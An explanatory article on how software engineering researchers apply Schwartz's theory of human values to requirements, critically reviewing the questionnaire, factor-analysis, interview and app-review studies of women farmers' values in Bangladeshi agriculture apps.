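# Measuring human values in apps and voice assistants for software requirements

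## Schwartz's theory of values and what requirements engineers want from it

Psychologists use the term "human values" for what a person treats as important guiding principles in life, such as honesty, independence or respect for tradition. Since about 2018, software engineering researchers, many of them at Monash University in Australia, have been studying which values people bring to the apps and voice assistants they use, and whether the products serve those values or go against them. They want to apply what they learn to requirements engineering, the part of software development in which people decide what a system has to do. Most of these researchers use a 1992 theory of values by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who developed it to compare people and cultures rather than for use in software.

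### Requirements, and how values came into them

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, or how well it must do it, that is specific enough to build and test. Functional requirements describe what the system does, such as a farming app showing tomorrow's rainfall for the user's district. Non-functional requirements set a standard for how it does so, such as showing the forecast within three seconds on a slow connection or encrypting the user's location before sending it anywhere. "The app respects farmers" is neither kind of requirement, because developers couldn't tell when they had met it and no test could show that they hadn't.

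Engineers use the term "elicitation" for the work of finding requirements. They interview future users and whoever is paying, run workshops, send out questionnaires, watch people at their jobs, read regulations and the manuals of older systems, and show people rough prototypes to see what annoys them. Once a product is on the market, they can also read its reviews. These methods work best for what people can say about a task. Values come up less readily, since a farmer talking about a weather app will mostly talk about weather. When a value does come up, an engineer can write a value requirement, which is a requirement whose stated reason is a value of the people it affects. For example, the weather app must work without an account because its users want to decide who knows what they grow.

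Public scandals did much to start the interest in values. *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (Perera, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) begins with cases such as the sixfold rise in airline ticket prices after the evacuation order for Hurricane Irma. *Measuring Bangladeshi Female Farmers' Values for Agriculture Mobile Applications Development* (Shams, Shahin and colleagues, 2020) adds an investigation in which 22 out of 36 menstruation apps passed intimate details to Facebook without their users' consent. The ticket-pricing software presumably did what its makers had specified, but nobody had specified that it should treat people fleeing a storm differently from people booking a holiday. Researchers who study values in software hope to get such requirements written down.

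### What Schwartz means by a value

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance" that guide people's lives. Trans-situational goals apply across many settings. Honesty, for example, may matter to someone at work, in sport, with family and with strangers, whereas an attitude or a norm usually concerns one kind of object or occasion. Most people attach at least some importance to most values, so people differ in how they rank them. Any real decision involves several values at once. Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey, gives the example of going to church, which may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflict with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

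The names in that example belong to Schwartz's ten value categories. He derives the categories from three requirements of human life: meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive and well. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, because conversations and groups break down if everybody acts on impulse. Each category contains value items, which are more specific values that express the same goal.

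| Value category | Central goal | Some of its value items |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself; creating, exploring | freedom, creativity, choosing own goals |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | pleasure, enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | ambitious, capable, influential |
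| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | wealth, authority |
| Security | A safe and stable society, stable relationships, a safe self | family security, social order, clean |
| Conformity | Holding back from acts that upset others or break social norms | politeness, obedient |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | devout, humble |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often deals with | helpful, honest, loyal |
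| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | equality, social justice, protecting the environment |

The rows of the table follow the order of the circle at the centre of the theory, where universalism, at one end of the table, sits next to self-direction, at the other. Categories that are next to each other on the circle have compatible goals, while those on opposite sides have conflicting ones. For example, pursuing personal success (achievement) does a person's social standing no harm (power), but it tends to get in the way of helping people who need her (benevolence). Schwartz summarises the circle as two oppositions. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposed to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposed to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism shares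 something with both openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations.

One of his laboratory studies shows why the oppositions between values matter for prediction. Ninety participants in Israel filled in a values questionnaire and then decided how to divide money between themselves and an anonymous group member. The cooperative choice meant giving up a little so that the other person got as much as possible. Among participants who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. In the other three groups, including those who rated both high, 35% to 43% did. A participant's benevolence rating was therefore of limited use for predicting cooperation without her power rating.

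Schwartz has held from the start that the boundaries between his ten values are arbitrary cuts in a continuum, like those between colours. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the continuum more finely, into 19 values. They split self-direction into thought and action, security into personal and societal, and universalism into tolerance, concern for people and care for nature. They also separated humility from tradition, and "face", the wish to keep up one's public image, from power. They tested the new scheme on 6,059 people in ten countries and could distinguish all 19 values statistically.

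The finer distinctions between values matter to anyone who wants to act on the results. Schwartz and colleagues describe an earlier study from Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, but concern for personal security did not. Similarly, a developer who hears that users value security doesn't yet know whether they mean the country's security or their own. Perera and colleagues and Shams and colleagues still used the original ten categories.

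### Two questionnaires and one subtraction

The Schwartz Value Survey, the older of Schwartz's two main instruments, presents two lists of value items. Each item has a short explanation, such as "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)". Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their own life, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). People with little schooling found this abstract exercise hard.

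Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) for them, and for children and the elderly. It consists of 40 short descriptions of people. One portrait for benevolence, quoted by Shams and colleagues, begins "It's very important to her to help the people around her" and adds that she wants to look after their wellbeing. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), so nobody has to mention values. Each category has three to six portraits, and its raw score is the average of their ratings.

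The European Social Survey has used a shorter version with 21 portraits since its first round. *Revision and Cross-Cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-Completion Modes* (2025), which Schwartz co-wrote, describes a new version with 20 simpler portraits. Anyone comparing studies should check whether high or low numbers mean greater similarity. In the 21-item version documented by GESIS, a German social science institute, 1 means "very much like me", the reverse of the farmers' questionnaire.

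*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports an average reliability of 0.64 for the 40-portrait version of the PVQ, with a range from 0.47 to 0.75 across the ten categories. Reliability here measures how closely people's answers to portraits of the same category go together. Its maximum is 1, and many psychologists like to see at least 0.7. The figure is lower partly because Schwartz deliberately chose varied portraits to cover broad categories. He also reports that the analysis separated all ten categories in only 44% of 97 samples. In 88%, it separated at least eight and blended one pair of neighbours. A difference between, say, conformity and tradition in a single group of users therefore deserves some caution.

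Raw averages have a further problem, which is that some people rate everything high. Schwartz corrects for this by centring:

value priority = mean rating of the category's items − the person's mean rating of all items

Suppose two women answer a shortened questionnaire with one portrait for each of the ten categories, and both give benevolence a 4. The first woman gives five of the other categories a 3, two a 2 and two a 1. Her mean is 2.5, so her priority for benevolence is 4 − 2.5 = +1.5, her highest. The second woman gives two categories a 6 and the other seven a 5. Her mean is 5.1, so the same answer gives benevolence a priority of 4 − 5.1 = −1.1, her lowest. This negative priority doesn't mean she dislikes benevolence. She chose "somewhat like me" for the person who helps others, but found the people in the other nine portraits more like herself.

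Schwartz's reason is that, as the money game illustrates, people act on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure relative importance. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, think the correction can discard meaningful information. A person who rates every value low may not be guided much by values, while someone with a high mean rating may be more "value-guided" in general, which they argue could be related to things such as a sense of direction in life. Software teams should take this objection seriously because, although they need centred scores to decide which of several values to serve first, those scores can't show whether users care enough about any of them to drop an app that gets it wrong.

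### Why Schwartz and not Rokeach

Others had measured values before Schwartz. Milton Rokeach published a list of 36 values in 1973 and had people rank them in two sets of 18. In his proposal for the European Social Survey, Schwartz objects that the list leaves out tradition and power and that Rokeach had no theory for choosing the items. Rokeach had aimed for a comprehensive and universal list, but Schwartz (1994) quotes him as saying that "no claim can yet be made" that he had one. Geert Hofstede's dimensions, which are based on data from IBM employees, distinguish national cultures, not individuals. Ronald Inglehart asked people to choose among goals for their country and placed them on a single scale from materialist to post-materialist. His results varied with the economy. When other researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed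 substantially.

Schwartz is judging his rivals here, and for use in a large European survey. But he has some evidence that his own list is comprehensive. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought it lacked, and the additions correlated with the existing categories as he expected, without forming an eleventh.

Among the software engineers, Perera and colleagues chose Schwartz's theory because it is the most cited and most widely applied of its kind, and Shams and colleagues add that it has been tested across cultures, religions, ages and levels of education. These are decent reasons to trust it as a theory of people, but they don't show how well it classifies statements about software. Perera and colleagues noticed this problem with sustainability, a common subject in their field. The theory has no item for it, so they had to file it under "protecting the environment" or "unity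 with nature". They also suggested that an item like "mature love" might need rewording before engineers could use it.

### Fifty-eight items, and where privacy belongs

Papers in software engineering regularly credit Schwartz with 58 values, but his own texts give 56 or 57. According to a footnote in *Basic Human Values*, he dropped one item from the 56-item survey and added two, which makes 57. *Investigating End-Users' Values in Agriculture Mobile Applications Development* (Shams, Shahin and colleagues, 2022) gives 58 items when describing the theory, but when describing the survey it gives lists of 30 and 27, which add up to 57.

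The figure of 58 very probably comes from a diagram. Perera and colleagues took their picture of the theory from *The Common Cause Handbook* (2011), a guide for campaigners from the Public Interest Research Centre in Wales, which has a map of value items spread around the circle. The Common Cause Foundation (2023) publishes a coloured version with 58 items. That is the original 56 plus the two later additions, with the item Schwartz dropped still included.

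The extra item matters little by itself, but there is another discrepancy. In the table of his proposal, Schwartz lists only 46 items as representing the categories. He scores each category using only items whose meaning is nearly the same across cultures. The other items on the map, including "inner harmony", "mature love" and "privacy", have a position on the circle but don't count towards any category.

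Privacy is the value that software people ask about most, but it is hard to place in Schwartz's theory. Schwartz's table lists it under none of the ten headings, and when Schwartz and colleagues went through the survey's items category by category in 2012, they did not list it under self-direction or security either. Perera and colleagues write that in Schwartz it "comes under Self-Direction". That is a fair reading of the map, where two items lie close together when the same people tend to find both important. Across 64,271 respondents in 68 countries, people who prize privacy tend to prize independence too. But a particular complaint about privacy may not be about independence. Someone may want her location kept from her employer, and someone else may want it kept from burglars, which is a concern about security.

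The item "healthy" is also hard to place. It belongs to the security region of the map, but Schwartz and colleagues found it in regions distant from security in 45% of 255 samples, and concluded that its meaning may vary considerably between cultures. For privacy, the safest answer is that Schwartz treats it as a value but does not give it one fixed category. His work therefore can't settle whether a study should classify privacy under self-direction or security, though the two choices will produce different profiles for the same users.

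### Sorting 1,350 papers

Perera and colleagues had to make that choice thousands of times. To find out how much attention their own field paid to values, they took all 1,350 papers published from 2015 to 2018 in two leading journals and in selected tracks of two leading conferences, and sorted them by Schwartz's categories and items. Researchers call this coding, which means assigning labels to pieces of text according to agreed definitions.

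In a pilot on 49 papers, the raters found that they could connect almost any paper with a value such as "helpful", "wisdom" or "influential", because a paper on testing helps testers and all research adds to knowledge. For the main study they therefore counted a paper as "directly relevant" only if its main aim was to define, refine, measure or validate a value, or to propose a way of addressing one in software. For each paper, two of seven raters read the title, abstract and keywords, and a third person stepped in when they could not agree.

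The raters judged 216 papers (16%) directly relevant and 1,105 not, and never reached agreement on the other 29. The share of relevant papers ranged from about 5% in one journal to about 81% in a conference track on software and society. "Helpful" was the most common item, with 38 papers, followed by privacy and protecting the environment, while 35 of the 58 items had no papers. Security was the most common category, with 80 papers, partly because of privacy. Raters could pair an item with any category, and in the journal where privacy was the only item they found, security was the only category. Perera and colleagues remark that software engineers think of privacy as a branch of security, regardless of where Schwartz's map places it.

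The 16% figure has become the standard citation for the claim that software engineering neglects values, which is a stronger claim than it supports. Perera and colleagues left out the specialist venues for requirements engineering and human-computer interaction, where work on values is most likely to appear, and they concede that nobody knows what the right percentage would be. There is no obvious reason for a paper on finding bugs faster to discuss social justice, for example. The uneven spread of papers across values is more informative than the overall percentage, although the 35 items with no papers include some that Schwartz himself does not use for scoring.

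Trust in a coding exercise depends largely on whether two people would code the same text the same way. Raw agreement overstates the coders' consistency when most texts get the same label. Suppose two people each mark ten of 100 reviews as containing complaints about privacy, and five of their choices are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, which is 90% of the reviews. If each had marked ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved, here (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

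Perera and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a related measure that allows for more raters. They report 0.92 for relevance, 0.87 for the category and 0.79 for the individual item. By a common convention, the first two count as "almost perfect" and the third as "substantial". However, they calculated these figures after the raters had discussed their disagreements, so the figures measure agreement reached through discussion. We don't know how well engineers would agree on an abstract's category without conferring, but the figure would probably be well below 0.87.

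Reading by hand is slow, about four minutes per abstract in the pilot, and Perera and colleagues planned to train software on their labels to classify larger collections. Evaluating an automatic detector requires two more measures, precision and recall. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 app reviews report a value violation, meaning that users perceive, or a researcher judges, that a product goes against one of the users' values. A program flags 80 reviews, and 60 of those are real reports. Its precision is the share of flagged reviews that are real reports, 60 out of 80, or 75%. Its recall is the share of all real reports that it finds, 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is easier to establish because someone only has to read the flagged reviews, while recall requires reading at least a sample of the rest. Both measures treat human labels as correct, so a detector can be trusted only as far as those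 labels can.

### Values people hold and qualities they want

The 38 papers under "helpful" raise a problem that kappa cannot reveal. One of them describes a web portal that helps newcomers make their first contribution to open-source software. For Schwartz, "helpful" is an item of benevolence, and a person who rates it high wants to work for the welfare of people around her. The raters reasonably applied the word to the portal because it helps its users, but in doing so they coded a quality of the product as a value that people hold. Nobody had asked the users whether helping others was a guiding principle for them.

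The same slip is easy to make with other words. In Schwartz's theory, security means the safety and stability of society, relationships and self. In a specification, it usually means that outsiders can't get at the data. Everyone wants a banking app that is secure in the engineer's sense, including people who rank Schwartz's security low among their values. Researchers are inconsistent too. Shams and colleagues (2022) list transparency and accessibility as human values, alongside freedom and tradition. Neither transparency nor accessibility is on Schwartz's list, and both look more like properties a person might want software to have.

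Schwartz similarly distinguishes values from traits. Words like "ambition" and "obedience" can name either, but a person may value creativity without being creative, or habitually conform without valuing conformity. He is also wary of inferring values from opinions about particular things, because several values can lie behind one opinion. Someone who picks free speech as the country's most important goal is probably tolerant and open-minded, but could also belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government will silence it. App reviews present the same problem because they are opinions about a particular thing. A one-star review that complains of hidden charges may come from someone who values honesty, wealth, or fairness to poorer customers, or from someone who just wanted a refund.

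Schwartz allows that people's priorities in a given setting may vary around their general ones, and notes that researchers can change the instructions of his questionnaires to ask about, for example, values at work. They could ask about values in phone use in the same way. The answers would still describe the person, and someone would have to work out what the phone should do about them.

For a developer, the two kinds of evidence differ most in that last step. A review complaining that an app asks for the user's location every morning leads almost directly to a requirement that the app ask once and accept a refusal. The developer can write, build and test that requirement without knowing the reviewer's values. A finding that users have a priority of +0.6 for self-direction is more plausibly about values, and it would probably still hold if they changed apps. But it fits many different features,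 so the developer needs another reason to choose among them.

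## Women farmers in Bangladesh: one group of users studied three ways

Rifat Ara Shams and her colleagues at Monash University have studied the users of farming apps in Bangladesh with a values questionnaire, with interviews and group discussions, and with app reviews. Largely the same women answered the questionnaire and joined the discussions, so we can ask whether the way they rank their values in the questionnaire matches the ranking they show when they talk about their phones.

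Women made up less than 20% of Bangladesh's agricultural workforce in 1999/2000 and 58% in 2019, according to figures that Shams and colleagues collected. In 2018, Google Play had 35 apps for Bangladeshi agriculture, offering weather forecasts and help with recognising and treating crop diseases. The charity Oxfam gave smartphones to 200 women farmers, 100 in the sandy north of the country and 100 on the southern coast, and arranged training in using the phones and apps. PROTIC, a project Oxfam runs with Monash, paid for the research, and the researchers recruited their participants from these 200 women.

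### Forty portraits in Bengali

In December 2019, Shams and colleagues surveyed 193 of the 200 women in their villages, using Schwartz's 40-portrait questionnaire (the PVQ). The other seven were unavailable. The researchers chose the portraits over Schwartz's older list of abstract values because about a quarter of Bangladeshi farmers have no schooling.

The team found no Bengali version of the PVQ, so Shams translated it herself. An independent translator who had never seen the questionnaire translated her version back into English, and the team found some inconsistencies with the original. Shams revised her translation, the same translator went through it again, and hardly any differences remained. Back-translation is a good way to catch wrong words, but it can't establish that a farmer on the coast understands a portrait of an adventurous woman the same way as a student in Jerusalem. The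 second check was also less independent than the first because the translator already knew an earlier draft.

The 193 women should have given 7,720 answers, but in 275 cases (3.6%) they left a portrait blank or ticked more than one box. The researchers filled these gaps by multiple imputation, which uses the rest of the data to estimate several plausible values for each missing answer. With so few gaps, the choice of method can't have mattered much.

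The researchers then centred the scores, so that each priority is relative to a woman's average rating. Conformity came first at 0.57, followed by security at 0.49. Stimulation was slightly below average (−0.11), hedonism well below it (−0.77), and power last at −1.25. On a six-point scale, the 1.8-point gap between conformity and power is large, but the 0.08-point gap between conformity and security is too small to base a design decision on.

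Power comes last in most of the countries that Schwartz has surveyed, so we learn little about these farmers from its position. Conformity in first place is more distinctive, since benevolence, universalism and self-direction usually lead. But a charity had selected, equipped and trained these women, and other women farmers in Bangladesh may differ from them. They also answered quickly. After a chat and an explanation of the study, they spent about 15 minutes on the 40 portraits and six background questions, or roughly 20 seconds on each. In a later discussion, one group of farmers from the same 200 told Shams that many of them were not fluent readers.

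People who are tired, hurried or unsure of a text may give much the same answer to everything, usually an agreeable one. Psychologists call the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content "acquiescence". Centring removes most of its effect from the priorities, but the next analysis of the same answers did not include this correction.

### Ten averages and three factors

In a second paper on the survey, Shams and colleagues looked for groups of farmers with similar values, so that developers could make a different app for each group. They first checked the reliability of each value category, which ranged from 0.54 for hedonism to 0.75 for benevolence. The average across the ten categories is 0.65, almost exactly what Schwartz reports for this questionnaire elsewhere. For the shorter version in the European Social Survey, GESIS reports reliabilities from 0.40 for tradition to 0.72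 for achievement. By this standard, the Bengali translation was as reliable as could be expected, although acquiescence also raises reliability, because it pushes all of a person's answers up together.

They then ran a factor analysis, a method for finding out whether a few underlying dimensions, or factors, can account for the correlations among many measurements. If pupils who do well in physics also tend to do well in mathematics, one factor can summarise much of both marks. The farmers' data consisted of ten numbers for each woman, one per value category. After standardisation each category has a variance of 1, so there are ten units of variance to explain, and a factor's "eigenvalue" is the number of units it accounts for. The first three eigenvalues were 4.478, 1.444 and 1.025, so the first factor accounted for 45% of the variance, the second 14% and the third 10%.

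Shams and colleagues kept these three factors because their eigenvalues exceeded 1, a common rule of thumb, though the third only just qualifies. Ten unrelated measurements on 193 people would by chance produce a third eigenvalue of about 1.1 to 1.2, so a more cautious analyst might have stopped at two. The analysis also couldn't have confirmed Schwartz's ten categories as ten factors, because it started from ten averages, and ten eigenvalues that add up to 10 can't all be greater than 1.

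The researchers then rotated the factors, redistributing the explained variance so that each category belongs as clearly as possible to one factor. Benevolence, security, conformity, universalism and tradition went to the first factor, self-direction and stimulation to the second, and power, achievement and hedonism to the third. The categories in each factor are next to one another on Schwartz's circle, which the researchers take as a sign that their result is accurate.

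It is some support, but they calculated the ten averages from the raw ratings and do not mention centring them, although they had centred the same data for the earlier paper. Without centring, the large first factor could come from some women giving higher ratings overall. For example, if half the women rate everything one point higher than the other half, and their ten category scores otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.63, any two categories will have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.40), or about 0.39. With ten equally correlated categories, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.39, or about 4.5. The first factor would then explain about 45% of the variance, the same as for the farmers, even though these women's values have no structure.

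The example shows only that a habit of high ratings could produce such a factor, but there is evidence that something similar usually happens. In five samples of uncentred value ratings from Britain, the United States and Iran, Borg and Bardi found a first factor that explained between 27% and 46% of the variance. People's scores on it correlated at 0.98 or more with their average rating, so the factor was in effect the average rating. Borg and Bardi also describe a study of personality questionnaires in which the expected five traits appeared very clearly among people with little formal education only after the researchers corrected for average ratings.

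The farmers' own results also suggest this. In Schwartz's theory, conformity, tradition and security conflict with self-direction and stimulation. Yet Shams and colleagues found a correlation of +0.74 between the factor containing conformity, tradition and security and the factor containing self-direction and stimulation. They report this as acceptable because it is below 0.85, the level at which two factors become hard to tell apart. But one would expect a strong positive correlation between largely opposed values if some women rated all the portraits higher than others did.

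We can't conclude that the first factor is worthless. *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, a review of the arguments about centring, lists several things a common factor in value ratings might represent, including response style, a wish to look good and a person's general level of motivation. It finds none of them proven to be the only cause, and adds that centring can introduce bias of its own. Strack and Dobewall used a compromise when they analysed European survey data from 33 countries. They gave acquiescence its own factor and looked for Schwartz's dimensions in the remaining variance. Anyone with the farmers' data could do the same to learn whether the three sets of values still appear.

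### Reading the fit statistics

Shams and colleagues also used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies in advance which measurements belong to which factor and then checks how well this model reproduces the correlations in the data. They first applied it to the 40 portraits, assigning each to the category Schwartz gives it. They write that the analysis "extracted" ten factors and that their data therefore match his theory. But they had put the ten factors into the model themselves, so the evidence for the theory has to come from how well the model fits.

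They report a p-value of .000 for the model and call it good because it is below a recommended 0.001. This is backwards, because the chi-square test behind that p-value assumes that the model fits exactly, and a tiny p-value means that the data contradict this. Many researchers reasonably discount the test because in large samples it rejects models over trivial misfit, but a significant result still can't count in the model's favour.

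Their other main measure is the RMSEA, an estimate of how badly a model misses the data, with a correction for its complexity. Lower is better. Many analysts accept values up to 0.08 and regard anything above 0.10 as poor. The paper gives an RMSEA of 0.085 and the formula for it:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / ((N − 1) × df)]

Here χ² is the chi-square value, df is the degrees of freedom and N is the number of people. The paper also gives a figure of 2.782 labelled chi-square, but this must be chi-square divided by df, since the usual limit of 3 applies to that ratio. Putting 2.782 into the formula gives √(1.782 / 192), or 0.096, which is still just under the paper's limit of 0.10.

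The three-factor solution has an RMSEA of 0.118, which would fail that limit. Here, however, the paper gives the recommended level as below 0.18. That may be a misprint for 0.08, which the model would also fail. The Tucker-Lewis index is 0.851, below its recommended minimum of 0.89, while two other indices pass. The researchers then fitted a final confirmatory model to data from the same 193 women they had used to derive the three factors, so it does not independently confirm them. For that model's fit, they mostly refer back to these figures.

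These problems are not unusual for Schwartz's questionnaires. *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, by Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, reports that the ten values were hard to tell apart in early confirmatory analyses of the European short version. The farmers' answers may be about as orderly as other people's, but the statistics in the paper on the farmers don't show that they are as orderly as it claims.

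### From factors to groups of women

The largest problem is that Shams and colleagues interpret the three factors as three groups of farmers. They describe the women in the first group as benevolent and conservative, those in the second as self-directed and adventurous, and those in the third as hedonist and powerful. But factor analysis groups measurements, and every woman has a score on all three factors. A school may find one factor for science marks and another for languages, and still have many pupils who are good at both or at neither. To find groups of farmers, the researchers would have needed a method that groups people, such as cluster analysis.

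The researchers recommend a different app strategy for each group. They write that apps for the first group should reflect its five values and not self-direction, stimulation, power, achievement or hedonism. A developer who took this literally might remove the tools that let a farmer compare prices and decide for herself, even though self-direction had a positive priority in the survey as a whole.

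The same paper reports how the ten categories relate to six facts about each woman, such as her age, area and household income. Hedonism, achievement and tradition differ by area, and power and security by income, all at the 1% level. Chance alone would produce less than one such result in 60 tests on average, so some of these differences are probably real. They are hard to use, though, because the tables give p-values and the share of variance explained (3% to 17%) but not which group scored higher. A developer can't tell, for example, whether women in the north or on the coast care more about tradition.

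### Asking about the apps

The survey did not cover apps. To study them in *Human Values in Mobile App Development*, Shams, Shahin and colleagues (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners, mostly developers, researchers and company heads, along with four staff of an international charity who passed farmers' wishes on to the developers. They also held four focus groups (moderated group discussions) with five farmers in each. Oxfam picked these 20 women from the 200 it had equipped. Only seven of the 200 had missed the survey, so at least 13 of the 20 must have filled in the questionnaire.

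Shams led all the conversations in Bengali. She asked the farmers about their goals in life, what help they got from the apps and which features they wanted, without ever using the word "values". With the practitioners, she explained Schwartz's theory before she began. The farmers met her at Oxfam's office, which they knew from earlier visits. It was a comfortable place to talk, but they may not have felt free to complain there about the apps, which Oxfam had arranged for them to learn.

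The researchers used the transcripts to list 22 values that participants expected the apps to reflect. They counted a value as present if at least one interviewee or focus group thought the apps reflected it and nobody denied this. They counted it as missing if at least one interviewee or focus group thought the apps ignored or violated it and nobody thought the apps reflected it. By these rules, 15 values were present and seven were missing.

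One interviewee or focus group was therefore enough for a value to count, and four values had only one. Accuracy came from a single interviewee, who said farmers had told him that the information was 90% accurate, and honesty came from another. Responsibility and safety came from one focus group each, while learning came from six interviewees and three groups. The rule gives all of these values equal weight, so "15 out of 22" doesn't mean that the apps do about two thirds of what farmers want.

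Eight of the 22 values are not on Schwartz's list: accuracy, learning, tidiness, simplicity, accessibility, safety, trust and user-friendliness. Most of these are qualities of a good product rather than guiding principles in life. They also overlap. For example, one focus group appears in the results both among those that found the apps simple and among those that found them lacking in user-friendliness.

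The practitioners named accessibility, pleasure, privacy, tradition, trust and user-friendliness as missing from the apps. The farmers named only safety and user-friendliness, neither of which is a Schwartz value. By "safety" they meant that the apps had no information about the crop diseases common in flood-prone areas, and for user-friendliness they asked for videos about diseases in prawns. Every Schwartz value listed as missing was therefore reported only by practitioners, to whom Shams had just explained the theory. The practitioners may well be right, since a farmer who has never heard what an app does with her data is unlikely to complain about privacy.

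Some of the labels are doubtful as well. Creativity counts as present partly because a developer said her team had tried to design the apps creatively, which describes the team. "Unity with nature", which in Schwartz's theory means fitting into the natural world, covers weather forecasts and a flood-resistant variety of rice. The women who praised the rice were pleased that heavy rain and cyclones could no longer destroy their crops, which sounds more like security. One person coded all the Bengali recordings, repeating the work three times and then discussing the codes with colleagues. This guards against carelessness, but it doesn't show how often a second coder would have chosen a different label.

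### Fourteen strategies

The same conversations yielded 14 strategies for getting farmers' values into apps. Three concern what the apps contain: new features, concise information for a particular crop, and regular updates. Two concern awareness: developers should learn about values and society, and both developers and farmers should change their mindset. Seven concern the way of working, including prioritizing values, respecting Bangladeshi culture, and involving users at every stage. The last two concern who on the team is responsible.

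Regular updates had wide support, from nine interviewees and two focus groups. One interviewee gave the example of a pesticide that works well today but is banned by the government six months later. If nobody corrects the app, farmers will keep using the pesticide. The request for updates is already close to a requirement, because a team could specify that banned products must be removed from the app within a set number of days, and then test whether they are.

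Participants were just as concrete about adapting apps to users' literacy. Three of the four focus groups and two interviewees wanted pictures or video in place of text. Farmers in one group said they would compare a diseased plant with the pictures to find the remedy. A practitioner complained that existing apps were full of scientific terms.

Another strategy is to narrow the gap between developers and farmers. Developers rarely visit villages, and farmers' requests reach them through field staff and managers. One interviewee said that these layers change the requests. Three of the focus groups independently asked for the people who build the apps to come and talk to them. The interviewees disagreed about who should examine feedback for values. One wanted a dedicated person or team, and another thought that product owners and designers should do it themselves. The researchers list both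 ideas as strategies.

The proposals for eliciting values are less convincing. One interviewee suggested an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares what they do. His example was to study how farmers talk when they ring a call centre, since the way people talk reflects their values. That might be worth studying, but it would not compare two versions of a product.

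The researchers sent the strategies to all 13 interviewees, and the nine who replied agreed with most of them. Three worried about the cost of new features, a dedicated team, regular visits and constant user involvement. Shams and colleagues singled out five strategies as especially important because earlier studies had suggested similar ones. Those studies came largely from the same research group, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it appears. Nobody had yet built an app using these strategies and compared it with an ordinary one.

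Four years later, *Strategies to Embed Human Values in Mobile Apps* (Shams, Shahin and colleagues, 2025) presented the same interviews, focus groups, 22 values and 14 strategies in five pages at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). The first interviews date from the winter of 2019–20, so the results describe "existing apps" as they were several years before the conference. The abstract mentions no trial of the strategies.

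### What reviewers wrote

The earliest of the Bangladesh studies, *Society-Oriented Applications Development* (Shams, Hussain and colleagues, 2020), used app reviews rather than a questionnaire or conversation. The researchers read 1,522 reviews of 29 Bangladeshi farming apps and sorted them by hand according to Schwartz's theory. They found that users expected 21 values from the apps, which reflected 11 of them. Later studies of app reviews have automated much of this reading and sorting.

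In later papers the group summarizes this as the apps ignoring or violating almost 50% of users' values. The figure is a share of the list of values, not of the reviews that were complaints or the users who were unhappy. An app that pleased nearly everybody on five values and annoyed one reviewer on each of five others would score 50%.

The reviewers are also a different population. People in many agricultural roles use these apps, and writing a Google Play review takes an account, the confidence to write in public and usually a strong opinion. A woman who learnt to use a smartphone in a charity's training course is not a typical reviewer. Still, ten of the 22 values from the interviews and focus groups also appear in the reviews, including independence, honesty, privacy and wealth. This overlap is a useful check on whether the interviews and focus groups produced an eccentric list, but a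 weaker check on whether the labels are right, because researchers from the same group assigned them in both studies with the same theory in mind.

### Power last, wealth praised

The survey and the conversations seem to disagree. The table compares the women's priorities with the values listed in the later study, including only values that belong to one of Schwartz's categories. It gives exact priorities where the highest and lowest categories matter for the comparison.

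| Value category | Priority in the survey | Farmers on the apps | Practitioners on the apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | +0.57, highest | nothing | nothing |
| Security | +0.49 | nothing under this label | security present |
| Tradition | positive | nothing | tradition missing |
| Universalism | positive | unity with nature present | unity with nature present |
| Self-direction | positive | independence present | independence and creativity present |
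| Stimulation | −0.11 | nothing | nothing |
| Hedonism | −0.77 | nothing | pleasure missing |
| Power | −1.25, lowest | wealth present | nothing |

Three of the four focus groups praised the apps for wealth, even though wealth belongs to power, the category the women put last by a wide margin. Three groups also praised the apps for social recognition, which is close to power on Schwartz's map. Conformity, which came top in the survey, has no counterpart among the 22 values.

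The survey questions are part of the explanation. The PVQ measures wealth with a portrait of a woman who wants to be rich and own expensive things. The other two portraits for power describe someone who wants people to do what she says and someone who always wants to make the decisions. The farmer whose story was labelled "wealth" read about prawns in an app after her husband had lost 60,000 taka in two years of fish farming. She asked him to let her try, and made 120,000 taka in a year. Women in another group said that they no longer had to ask their husbands for money and could pay for their children's education. A woman can want all this and still truthfully say that the woman in the wealth portrait is not like her. In Schwartz's terms, her income may serve security, independence or the welfare of her family.

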